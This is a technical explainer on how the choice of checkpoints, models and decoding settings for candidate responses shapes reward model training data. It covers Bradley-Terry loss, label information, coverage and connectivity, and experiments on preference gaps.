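# Generating candidate responses for reward model training: checkpoints, decoding settings and the bias they leave

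## What a reward model is and what it is trained on

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred, so that it gives higher numbers to the responses judges like better. They then use those numbers to train a language model, because that training involves far more responses than people could read. The responses generated for judges to compare are called candidates, and they usually come from language models too.

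### Language models and the ways to train them

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, give a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens for the first Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To generate a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

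π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Two runs on the same prompt can give different text, so one model can supply several candidates. Decoding parameters such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, change the distribution without changing the model's weights.

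The policy is the language model that developers want to train with the reward model's scores. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and one training run can produce many.

Three ways of fine-tuning a model recur in this subject. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example answers. For Qwen, Bai and colleagues masked out the users' text so that only the answers contributed to the loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores responses generated by the model being trained, called the policy, and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more probable. When the scores come from a reward model fitted to preferences, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy on pairs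 of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The Qwen team followed this approach a year later. Starting from an SFT model, the pipeline has five steps.

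1. Developers collect prompts. OpenAI used about 33,000 for its reward model, some from users of its programming interface and some from hired labelers. The Qwen team sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for variety and difficulty.
2. One or more models generate several candidates for each prompt. Most of OpenAI's came from SFT models and some from models that had already been through RL. The Qwen team used models of different sizes and different sampling strategies.
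3. Judges compare the candidates. OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Qwen's annotators scored responses, and the team formed pairs from the scores. The judge can also be a language model working from written instructions.
4. Developers fit the reward model to the comparisons. They usually start from a language model, remove the layer that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number.
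5. They train the policy by RL on that number. OpenAI subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the SFT model, as a guard against overoptimization, in which the score goes on rising while true quality falls.

The models, decoding settings and prompts used in the second step together determine the candidate distribution, which is the distribution that candidates are drawn from. The third step turns candidates into preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the judge's pick labeled "chosen" and the other labeled "rejected".

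Judges can choose only among the responses they are shown. If every candidate for a prompt contains the same mistake, the comparisons can't show that the mistake is bad. If every candidate is long, the comparisons can't show whether judges would have liked a short one. A judge shown two poor answers still picks one, and the pair is recorded in the same way as a pair in which the chosen response was excellent.

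The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their rankings predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, and the choices of labelers held out of the training data 69.6% of the time. By this measure, the reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would, but only on the kind of candidates that OpenAI's models had generated.

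### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Judges supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state it in this form, where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x:

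P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between the two rewards is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that a judge picks the first response, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 2 means odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1.

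To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

with the natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one, equals 0.69 when the two scores are level, and grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the order is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

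How strongly a training pair affects the scores depends on the weight 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. The weight approaches 1 when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, equals one half when the scores are equal, and approaches 0 when the chosen response scores far higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains the last case correctly, but its description of the weight as largest for pairs with similar scores is not quite right.

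The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because judges compare responses to the same prompt. The data therefore doesn't determine what a score of zero means. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point before starting RL by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

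The scores of a finished reward model need the same care. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Amazon's published recipe for fine-tuning an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues ran one open reward model over several public preference datasets. The chosen responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08 on Arena Human Preference, compared with −4.23 and −8.41 on HH-RLHF. The training objective gives meaning to the gaps between chosen and rejected responses, which are 4.98 and 4.18. The averages don't show that the rejected responses in the first dataset are better than the chosen ones in the second, and Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets this way.

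Giving each response a single number also limits which preferences a reward model can represent. If A has a higher reward than B, and B than C, then A must have a higher reward than C, but real judgments can be circular. Suppose the data hold one comparison each of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these best by giving all three the same reward, which makes either response in a pair equally likely to win. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, when the data do not fit the model, training leads to the closest available approximation to the judges' true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. A pair that never occurs has zero weight, so whatever the reward model outputs for it is extrapolation.

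DPO uses the same formula with a substitution, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out. In place of a separate reward it puts

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, commonly the SFT checkpoint, and β is a positive constant. A response counts as highly rewarded when the policy has become more likely than the reference to generate it. DPO therefore removes the fourth step of the pipeline and keeps the first three, including its dependence on the candidates.

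### From a ranking to pairs

When a judge ranks K candidates, the ranking gives a comparison for every pair, or K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Four candidates give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings to collect comparisons faster.

The 36 pairs are correlated because they come from the same nine responses and the same labeler. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could take part in up to K − 1 separate updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing their summed loss by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine candidates counts no more in training than one with four. Processing the pairs together also saved computation, because the reward model scored each response only once.

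Take an invented prompt: "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Suppose a model generates four candidates:

- A: "About ten minutes. Then put it in cold water, which stops the cooking."
- B: "Ten minutes."
- C: "That depends on your taste and on the egg."
- D: "Two minutes."

A judge ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Suppose that, partway through its training, the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2, B 0.7, C 0.9 and D −0.8. For the pair in which A beats B the margin is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The reward model thus assigns a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 to the judge's choice, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The same arithmetic for all six pairs gives:

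| Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| A | C | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| A | D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B | C | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| C | D | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The average loss is 0.39. The largest part comes from B and C, the only pair the reward model ranks in the wrong order. It scores the evasive answer (C) above the curt but correct one (B). The next update changes this pair the most, raising B's score and lowering C's. The three pairs with D change little because the reward model already ranks them correctly.

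If the model had generated only C and D, the judge would have picked C, and the data would contain a single pair in which an evasive answer beats a wrong one. The loss on this prompt would then be the same whether the reward model gave A a reward of 5 or −5. The reward model might still score A well because of what it had learned from other prompts, but this judge's comparison would not have helped it do so.

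### Where developers use learned reward models now

Developers now use learned reward models alongside automatic answer checkers and language models that act as judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that checkers are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify, while preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque. Chang and colleagues use checkers for reasoning and coding and a model judge for instruction following and web search. They use a Bradley–Terry reward model only in the last stage, for open-ended quality, because they consider a learned score the easiest to game. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA likewise put RLHF after RL on verifiable rewards and on software engineering. Some developers have replaced the single-number, or scalar, reward model with a generative one, a language model that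 writes out its assessment. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes two candidates, reasons through their strengths and weaknesses, and then scores and ranks them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models, and the policy itself now grades responses against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. All these developers publish their methods, and closed laboratories may work differently. Generative reward models can still depend on candidate responses for their training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one by RL on preference datasets, with a reward that compared its rankings and helpfulness scores for two responses with those on record.

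## Why the range of candidates matters

Two comparisons can take a judge the same time but differ greatly in how much they improve the reward model. The range of candidates affects how much each label narrows the estimate of the reward, which traits of a response the reward model can learn to value, and whether the comparisons place all the responses on one scale.

### Information in one label

Suppose that responses to a prompt differ in a single trait, such as how complete the answer is, and that the true reward is a weight w times the amount of that trait. The developer wants to estimate w. If two responses differ by d in the trait, their margin is wd, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the fuller answer a probability p = σ(wd) of winning. Statisticians measure how much an observation contributes to an estimate by its Fisher information. For one label it is

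I(w) = d² p(1 − p)

This is the second derivative of the loss −log σ(wd) with respect to w, and it comes out the same whichever response wins. A large value means that the loss curves steeply around its minimum, so the data rule out values of w that are far from the best fit. With n labels from pairs of this kind, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nI). For w = 1 the formula gives:

| Difference d | Probability that the better response wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
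|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 350 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.02 | 4,700 |

At d = 0.2, the better response wins 55% of the time if w = 1 and 60% if w = 2, a difference that takes many labels to detect. At d = 8, it practically always wins under either value of w. At d = 2.4, the worse response wins about 1 time in 12 if w = 1 and about 1 in 120 if w = 2, a difference that can be detected with a few hundred labels. Labels on near-duplicates and on very uneven pairs therefore provide little information about w. For other values of w, a label is still most informative when the margin, w × d, is about 2.4.

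*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) puts the peak near a 50–50 split instead, because it measures information about the margin rather than the weight. Information about the margin is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the responses are equally good. The two results are compatible because the weight is the margin divided by d, and dividing by the small d of near-duplicates magnifies the error. The paper also models an inattentive judge, whose choices follow only a fraction β of the true margin. The maximum information about the margin then falls with the square of β, so at β = 0.5 it is a quarter of what it was. In the one-trait example, wider differences can make up for this. If β is known to be 0.5, the best value of d rises from 2.4 to 4.8.

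Real responses differ in many traits at once. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, represent each response by an embedding, the list of numbers that a reward model computes just before its final layer. The information in a label is then a matrix, p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred and δ is the difference between the two embeddings. They conclude that a good set of comparisons combines varied embeddings with moderate differences in reward. They compare a pair with a large difference in reward to a chess game between a world champion and a newbie, which reveals little about either player's ability.

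With several traits, two very different responses can be evenly matched. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have a weight of 1, and one response is ahead by 3 in accuracy but behind by 3 in clarity. The margin is 0 and p is 0.5, but δ is large, so the label is very informative about how judges trade accuracy against clarity. It contains no information about the sum of the two weights. Estimating that sum requires pairs where one response is ahead overall.

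Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a different argument for near-ties. They want to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. For a pair with a wide margin, the winner may be clear long before the exact margin is, and more labels on that pair don't improve the prediction. Their method picks the pair for which uncertainty about the margin most exceeds the margin's estimated size. In their example, there are K independent traits with one pair to test each, and every margin is 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Always querying the pair with the most uncertain margin takes on the order of K/ε² labels, while their method takes on the order of K + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With K = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

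This argument applies to choosing which existing pairs to label, and it doesn't justify generating near-ties on purpose. Half of the 200 labels in the example go to the single near-tie, so a collection full of near-ties would need many labels to be judged accurately.

### Coverage

If a trait never differs within a pair, d is 0 for that trait in every comparison, so the comparisons give no information about its weight, however many labels are collected. Suppose that for some prompts both candidates cite sources and for the other prompts neither does. The dataset then contains plenty of responses with and without citations, but no judge has ever chosen between a response with citations and one without. Citations will still affect the finished reward model's scores, because it starts from a language model that already has associations with them, but the comparisons will have done nothing to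 correct that effect.

Coverage also fails when two traits always change together. If the more accurate response in every pair is longer by the same amount, a reward model that scores only accuracy and one that scores only length can produce identical margins. For rewards that are linear in the traits, Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with the smallest eigenvalue of the average of δδᵀ, after scaling the traits by how much they vary in the responses that matter. This eigenvalue corresponds to the combination of traits that the comparisons test least.

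In a simple example, the responses in each pair differ by 1 in accuracy and 1 in length, while in the responses that matter the two traits vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 if the more accurate response is always the longer one, 0.2 if it is the shorter one in a tenth of the pairs, and 1 if it is the shorter one in half of them. A small number of pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter is enough to make the two weights separable, though estimating them well then takes more labels.

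### Connectivity

The egg-boiling answers from the previous section show a different kind of gap in the data. The reward model gave them 1.2 (A), 0.7 (B), 0.9 (C) and −0.8 (D). Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the rewards of C and D would leave the margins within the two pairs at 0.5 and 1.7, so the loss wouldn't change, but "Two minutes" (D) would now score 9.2 and the full, correct answer (A) only 1.2.

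Adding the same constant to all four rewards would be harmless, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) rules this out by requiring the scores to sum to zero. That constraint is enough when the comparisons link all the responses. But if no comparison links A and B to C and D, adding 5 to C and D and subtracting 5 from A and B leaves the sum unchanged, so only the network's generalization from other prompts determines how the two groups rank against each other.

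This can happen whenever developers form pairs within a source. If one model writes both responses in some pairs and another model writes both in the rest, no label compares the two models directly. Normally, no label compares responses to different prompts either. That doesn't harm rankings within a prompt, but Shen and colleagues found that letting annotators compare responses across prompts made labeling considerably more efficient.

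Pukdee and colleagues turn the idea into a number that applies to any class of reward models. Let P describe how often judges compare each pair, let Q be the distribution of responses on which the reward model has to work, and let H be the set of reward functions that the model can represent. For a function f, write Δf for its margin on a pair. The connectivity is

λ(P, Q; H) = inf over f, g in H of E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_Q(f − g)

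The numerator is the average squared difference between the margins that two reward functions assign to the pairs judges compare. The denominator measures how much the two functions disagree on the responses in Q, as a variance over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The infimum picks out the two functions whose disagreement on Q shows up least in the comparisons. If λ is 0, some reward functions rank the responses in Q differently but are hard or impossible to tell apart using the comparisons.

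The comparison graph has a point for each response and a link for each compared pair, weighted by how often that pair is compared. When every response has its own free score, λ is the number of responses times the graph's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard a graph is to cut in two. In the egg example, λ is 0. If one comparison in ten is between B and C and the rest are split equally between the original two pairs, λ rises to 0.36. If all six pairs are equally common, it is 2.67. Drawing more candidates per prompt makes more links possible. When rewards are linear in a set of traits, λ is the smallest eigenvalue used above for coverage, so the same definition applies to both problems.

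Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the learned margins is at most a constant times

C(n) / (c λ)

where C(n) grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of comparisons n. The factor c is p(1 − p) at the largest margin that the model can represent, so the penalty for hopeless mismatches appears here as well. The error matters only when it reverses the order of two responses, which can't happen while it is smaller than the true margin. A reward model thus orders pairs correctly when the true margins are large or its estimates are precise.

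They tested this on synthetic data. Sixteen random vectors served as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network defined the true reward, between −1 and 1. They trained a second network of the same design on simulated comparisons and measured how often it ordered two responses correctly. To test the effect of margin, they kept the ranking of the responses but spaced their rewards evenly, so that no two were very close. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, most of all for the pairs that had been closest. The advantage shrank with more comparisons.

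They varied connectivity by drawing rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(α × reward), for α from −16 to 16. They adjusted the chosen responses so that the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward stayed exactly correct. Estimated connectivity was 0.03 at α = −16, peaked at 3.97 at α = −0.5, and fell to 0.006 at α = 16. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

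Pukdee and colleagues describe the two ends as overly easy and overly hard negatives. But the chosen responses shift along with the rejected ones, so at one end both members of a pair come mostly from the worst responses, and at the other end both come mostly from the best. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a narrow range of quality than against pairing good responses with bad ones.

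In a further test, choosing the rejected responses to maximize connectivity improved accuracy when the true rewards were far apart. It made no difference when the rewards were close together, because the margins were too small to learn.

They also computed connectivity for real preference datasets. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

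| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's better coverage of the test comparisons. However, the evidence comes from only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of a test set from the same source. Connectivity also doesn't explain the order of the bottom two, since HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy.

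### Experiments on the size of the gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, asked whether the reward gaps in preference data should be diverse or consistent. Their argument starts from the fact that most datasets contain one label per pair. If the chosen response would win with probability p, an ideal loss would give the recorded order a weight of p and the opposite order a weight of 1 − p. Actual training gives the recorded order a weight of 1. They derive this mean squared error between the two losses:

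[Var(p) + (1 − E p)²] × E[margin²]

The first factor is small when the values of p are high and similar, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent gaps. A weakness of the derivation is that it averages the two factors separately, although p depends on the margin. For a single pair, the squared error is ((1 − p) × margin)², which is 0 at a margin of 0, peaks at a margin of about 1.28 and then declines. This favors wide gaps over moderate ones but gives no reason to discard ties.

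Their experiments are stronger evidence. They used three open models from 2023 and HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. For each model, they trained a first reward model on all the pairs reserved for reward modelling and sorted the pairs by the absolute gap between the two responses' scores. They then kept the pairs with the widest gaps, in subsets ranging from 40% to 90% of the total. They trained a new reward model on each subset, used it to train a policy by RL, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the chosen responses in the test data. Random subsets of the same sizes served as controls. The table gives the win rates for the best-performing subset of each kind.

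| Model | Before RL | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share kept by gap | Mean gap, all pairs and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% | 1.11, 2.05 |
| Llama-2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% | 1.28, 1.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% | 1.33, 2.13 |

Filtering by gap also helped when Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with DPO, raising the win rate from 66.8% with all pairs to 73.6%. When they kept the pairs with the narrowest gaps instead, reward model accuracy fell below 50%.

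These results fit the information formula fairly well. Filtering raised the average gap from between 1.1 and 1.3 to about 2, closer to the peak at 2.4. Lin and colleagues report that keeping 50% to 60% of the data works best. They suspect that smaller subsets teach the reward model too simple a preference, which would be a loss of coverage. The size of the benefit is less certain, because each figure is the best result from several subsets, measured on 512 test prompts. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full data by more than four points.

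Filtering also removed noisy labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, compared with 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping mistaken labels, so the improvement alone does not show that close pairs with correct labels are harmful.

In an earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects more clearly. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged over the ten models. Unlike the gap that Lin and colleagues used, this number can be negative, and it was for about a quarter of the pairs. For those pairs, the models on average scored the rejected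 response higher, even after training on the human's label.

Wang and colleagues checked the strength measure against GPT-4's labels on validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each.

- The weakest 20% of the data produced reward models that did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing the labels improved them, so most of these pairs probably had the wrong label.
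- Pairs between the 20% and 40% marks, with a strength near zero, gave an accuracy of about 50%.
- The remaining pairs all helped, but the strongest tenth did not give the best result on its own. The training loss on it quickly fell to almost zero, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned surface patterns.

The second and third results match the theory. A reward model learns little from near-ties, and it learns less from the most lopsided pairs than from those in between. The first result is about label errors, which the information formula leaves out. Even a pair with a wide gap in true quality can harm training if the judge picks the wrong response, so careful judging is still necessary with a wider range of candidates.

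Both studies sorted pairs that already had labels, using reward models trained on those same pairs. But a developer generating candidates has to aim for a suitable gap between the two responses before any judge has seen them. Wang and colleagues note that the usual method, sampling both responses from one SFT model, gives mostly pairs with low preference strength.

### Wording, quality and values

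Candidates can be diverse in wording, quality or the values they reflect, and more diversity in one does not imply more in the others. In one near-tie from Wang and colleagues' data, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap between them was 0.0027. A diversity measure based on distinct words would rate this pair as varied, but a judge has almost no reason to prefer either response.

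Two responses differ in quality when nearly all judges, given time to check, would rank them the same way. For example, one response might say to boil an egg for ten minutes to get a firm yolk, and the other might say two minutes. The calculation of the best gap applies most directly to these differences. A developer can usefully widen them by mixing stronger and weaker responses, up to the point where the winner becomes obvious.

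Differences in values concern priorities, such as how far a model should help with a request that may hurt someone else. One strong preference in HH-RLHF, with a gap of 9.16, is for refusing to give out a singer's home address over supplying one. If that gap is right, almost every judge would choose the refusal, and another label on the pair would add very little. Judges might split more evenly on a question about which part of town the singer lives in, so their labels might reveal more about how they weigh helpfulness against privacy.

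Judges can split closely over two responses because they disagree with each other or because individual judges are inconsistent. Suppose 60 of 100 judges always prefer a blunt answer and 40 always prefer a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a margin of log(60/40), or 0.41, the same margin it would fit if every judge chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. Candidates that differ in values let a developer measure the average preference, but a reward model that gives each response a single number can't represent the disagreement among judges.

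## Choosing the checkpoints and models that write the candidates

When one SFT model generates both responses, most pairs are close in quality. A developer who wants wider gaps can use models of different strength, such as checkpoints from several stages of the policy's training, several sizes of the same model family, or models trained by other organizations. The choice mainly changes which responses are rejected, and the rejected responses determine which faults the reward model learns to score low.

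### The available sources

When a single policy writes both candidates, the rejected response is the worse of two samples from the same distribution. It usually has the same tone and format as the chosen one, and loses because of a wrong step, a missed condition or weaker wording. These comparisons are relevant because the reward model has to score responses with the same faults as soon as RL begins. Generation is simple because the developer runs only one model. Judging takes more effort, since a careless judge will get many close pairs wrong.

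Earlier checkpoints of the policy add cruder faults. An early SFT checkpoint is more likely to ignore half of an instruction or stop before the answer is complete. An RL checkpoint tends to generate fluent, well-formatted text, so its faults are more often padding or a confident error. Checkpoints need no extra training, only storage. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and one with 72 billion takes up 144. The developer has to save checkpoints during the run, because recovering a discarded one requires repeating the training.

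A smaller model fine-tuned on the same data has much the same style as the policy but knows less and makes more reasoning mistakes, so its rejected responses tend to look right but be wrong. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about a fifth as much as one with 7 billion. Each size needs its own fine-tuning, but a developer that releases a family of models already has the smaller ones. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

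A weak outside model contributes errors that the policy may never make. A much stronger one wins most of its comparisons, so the policy's typical responses become the rejected ones, and the reward model gets examples of better answers. The developer pays for access or hosting, and the license must allow training on the outputs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives a permissive license as one reason for choosing Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, as the initial data generator. Outside models also format and refuse in their own ways, which makes it easy to tell which model wrote a response.

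### A worked example with two checkpoints

Suppose a single number measures the quality of a response, and the better response always wins. Suppose this number is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for an early SFT checkpoint and 2 for an RL checkpoint, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

If both responses come from the RL checkpoint, the difference between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2. The average absolute difference is 2/√π, or about 1.13. On average, the rejected response falls below the checkpoint's mean of 2 by half that amount, at 2 − 0.56 = 1.44.

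If one response comes from each checkpoint, the difference has a mean of 2. The RL checkpoint's response wins with a probability of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For two checkpoints whose means differ by δ, the average size of the gap is

E|D| = δ(2Φ(δ/√2) − 1) + (2/√π) e^(−δ²/4)

At δ = 2, this is 2.10. The midpoint between the two means is 1, so the rejected responses average 1 − 2.10/2 = −0.05. The early checkpoint writes 92% of them.

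In the table, the RL checkpoint has a fixed mean of 2, and the checkpoint that generates the other response varies. The last column drops the assumption that the better response always wins. Instead, judges choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, with quality as the reward, and the column shows the information formula from the previous section, d²p(1 − p), averaged over the pairs.

| Mean quality of the other checkpoint | Average quality of rejected responses | Share of rejected responses from the other checkpoint | Pairs with both responses above 1 | Information per label |
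|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the RL checkpoint itself) | 1.44 | – | 71% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 76% | 42% | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 92% | 13% | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.01 | 98% | 2% | 0.31 |

The RL checkpoint's responses score above 1 about 84% of the time, so the fourth column shows how often judges compare two responses that both meet the standard the policy has already reached. Pairing the RL checkpoint with the early one raises the information per label by almost half but cuts the share of these comparisons from 71% to 13%. Using an even earlier checkpoint, with a mean of −1, adds hardly any more information and nearly eliminates these comparisons. A checkpoint with a mean of 1 preserves more of them but adds less information.

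The extra information is about how much quality counts overall, which helps the reward model separate good responses from poor ones. But RL and best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, both depend on how well the reward model ranks good responses against each other. The reward model could also learn a source shortcut and predict the preference in 92% of the mixed pairs by recognizing the early checkpoint's style.

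A developer can get both kinds of pair by drawing two responses from each checkpoint and having the judge rank all four. Of the six resulting pairs, four compare the checkpoints with each other, one compares two early responses, and one compares two RL responses. The four cross-checkpoint pairs put both groups' scores on the same scale, and the RL pair still gives every prompt a comparison at the top of the quality range.

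Real checkpoints differ less consistently than this. On an easy prompt both may answer correctly, and an early checkpoint may beat a later one on brevity. A small trial gives a rough estimate of the distance δ between them, because the later checkpoint's share of wins corresponds to Φ(δ/√2). A share of 76% suggests that δ is about 1, and 92% that it is about 2. Judges' mistakes pull the share toward 50%, so the estimate will usually be too low.

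### What laboratories have reported

Most published recipes combine several of the developer's own models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the human-written references. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta took the two responses to each prompt from two variants of the model and varied the temperature. For Llama 3 (2024), the company used pairs of models trained on different data mixes with different methods, so that one might be stronger at code than the other, for example.

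Alibaba used models of different sizes to generate the candidates for its first Qwen reward model, which it tested on two of its own datasets in 2023. The reward model correctly predicted 74.8% of the labels when the responses came from models that had not been through RLHF, and 69.7% when the set included responses from models that had. Based on the worked example, we would expect such a drop if later models generate closer pairs, though the two sets may also differ in other ways.

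For Qwen2.5, the Qwen Team generated responses with checkpoints trained with SFT, DPO or RL, at various stages of training and at several temperatures. People and automated systems both labeled the pairs. The team then added the data it had used for DPO, about 150,000 pairs on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. The SFT model alone generated these responses. A response counted as chosen if it passed a check, such as running the code or matching the known answer, and as rejected if it failed, so these labels depended much less on taste. The team later used the reward model's training prompts for RL, so the reward model's training had at least included comparisons on the prompts it would have to score.

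NVIDIA generated the preference data for Nemotron-4 340B with several intermediate models picked at random, to make the responses diverse. It then added what it called more challenging examples, in which its best model at the time wrote all the responses to a prompt. In the worked example, this would mean adding pairs from the RL checkpoint alone to a dataset of mixed pairs.

However, NVIDIA used these pairs to train the policy. It trained its reward model on only about 10,000 human-annotated examples, a dataset called HelpSteer2, and then used that model to judge the synthetic pairs. The recipe suggests what range of candidates NVIDIA considered useful, but it doesn't show that such a range produces a better reward model.

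The report shows that close pairs are harder to judge. NVIDIA compared its reward model with a language model acting as a judge on RewardBench, a public test of preference judgments. In the category where the two responses are hardest to tell apart, the reward model picked the right response 87% of the time and the language model 54%, where guessing would get 50%. NVIDIA used the language model to judge its early rounds of data and the reward model for later ones. A developer who adds pairs from a single strong model should first check that the judge can tell those responses apart.

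Mixing models also meant that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones while others were much worse. DPO takes into account which response was preferred, but not by how much. NVIDIA found that DPO unnecessarily lowered the probability of good rejected responses, and it developed a variant that uses the gap between the two responses' reward model scores as its target. A Bradley–Terry reward model has a similar problem when each pair has only one label.

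These accounts, all from 2024 or earlier, recommend that developers use more than one model, but they don't recommend specific proportions. None includes an experiment that changes only the mix of checkpoints and measures the effect on the reward model.

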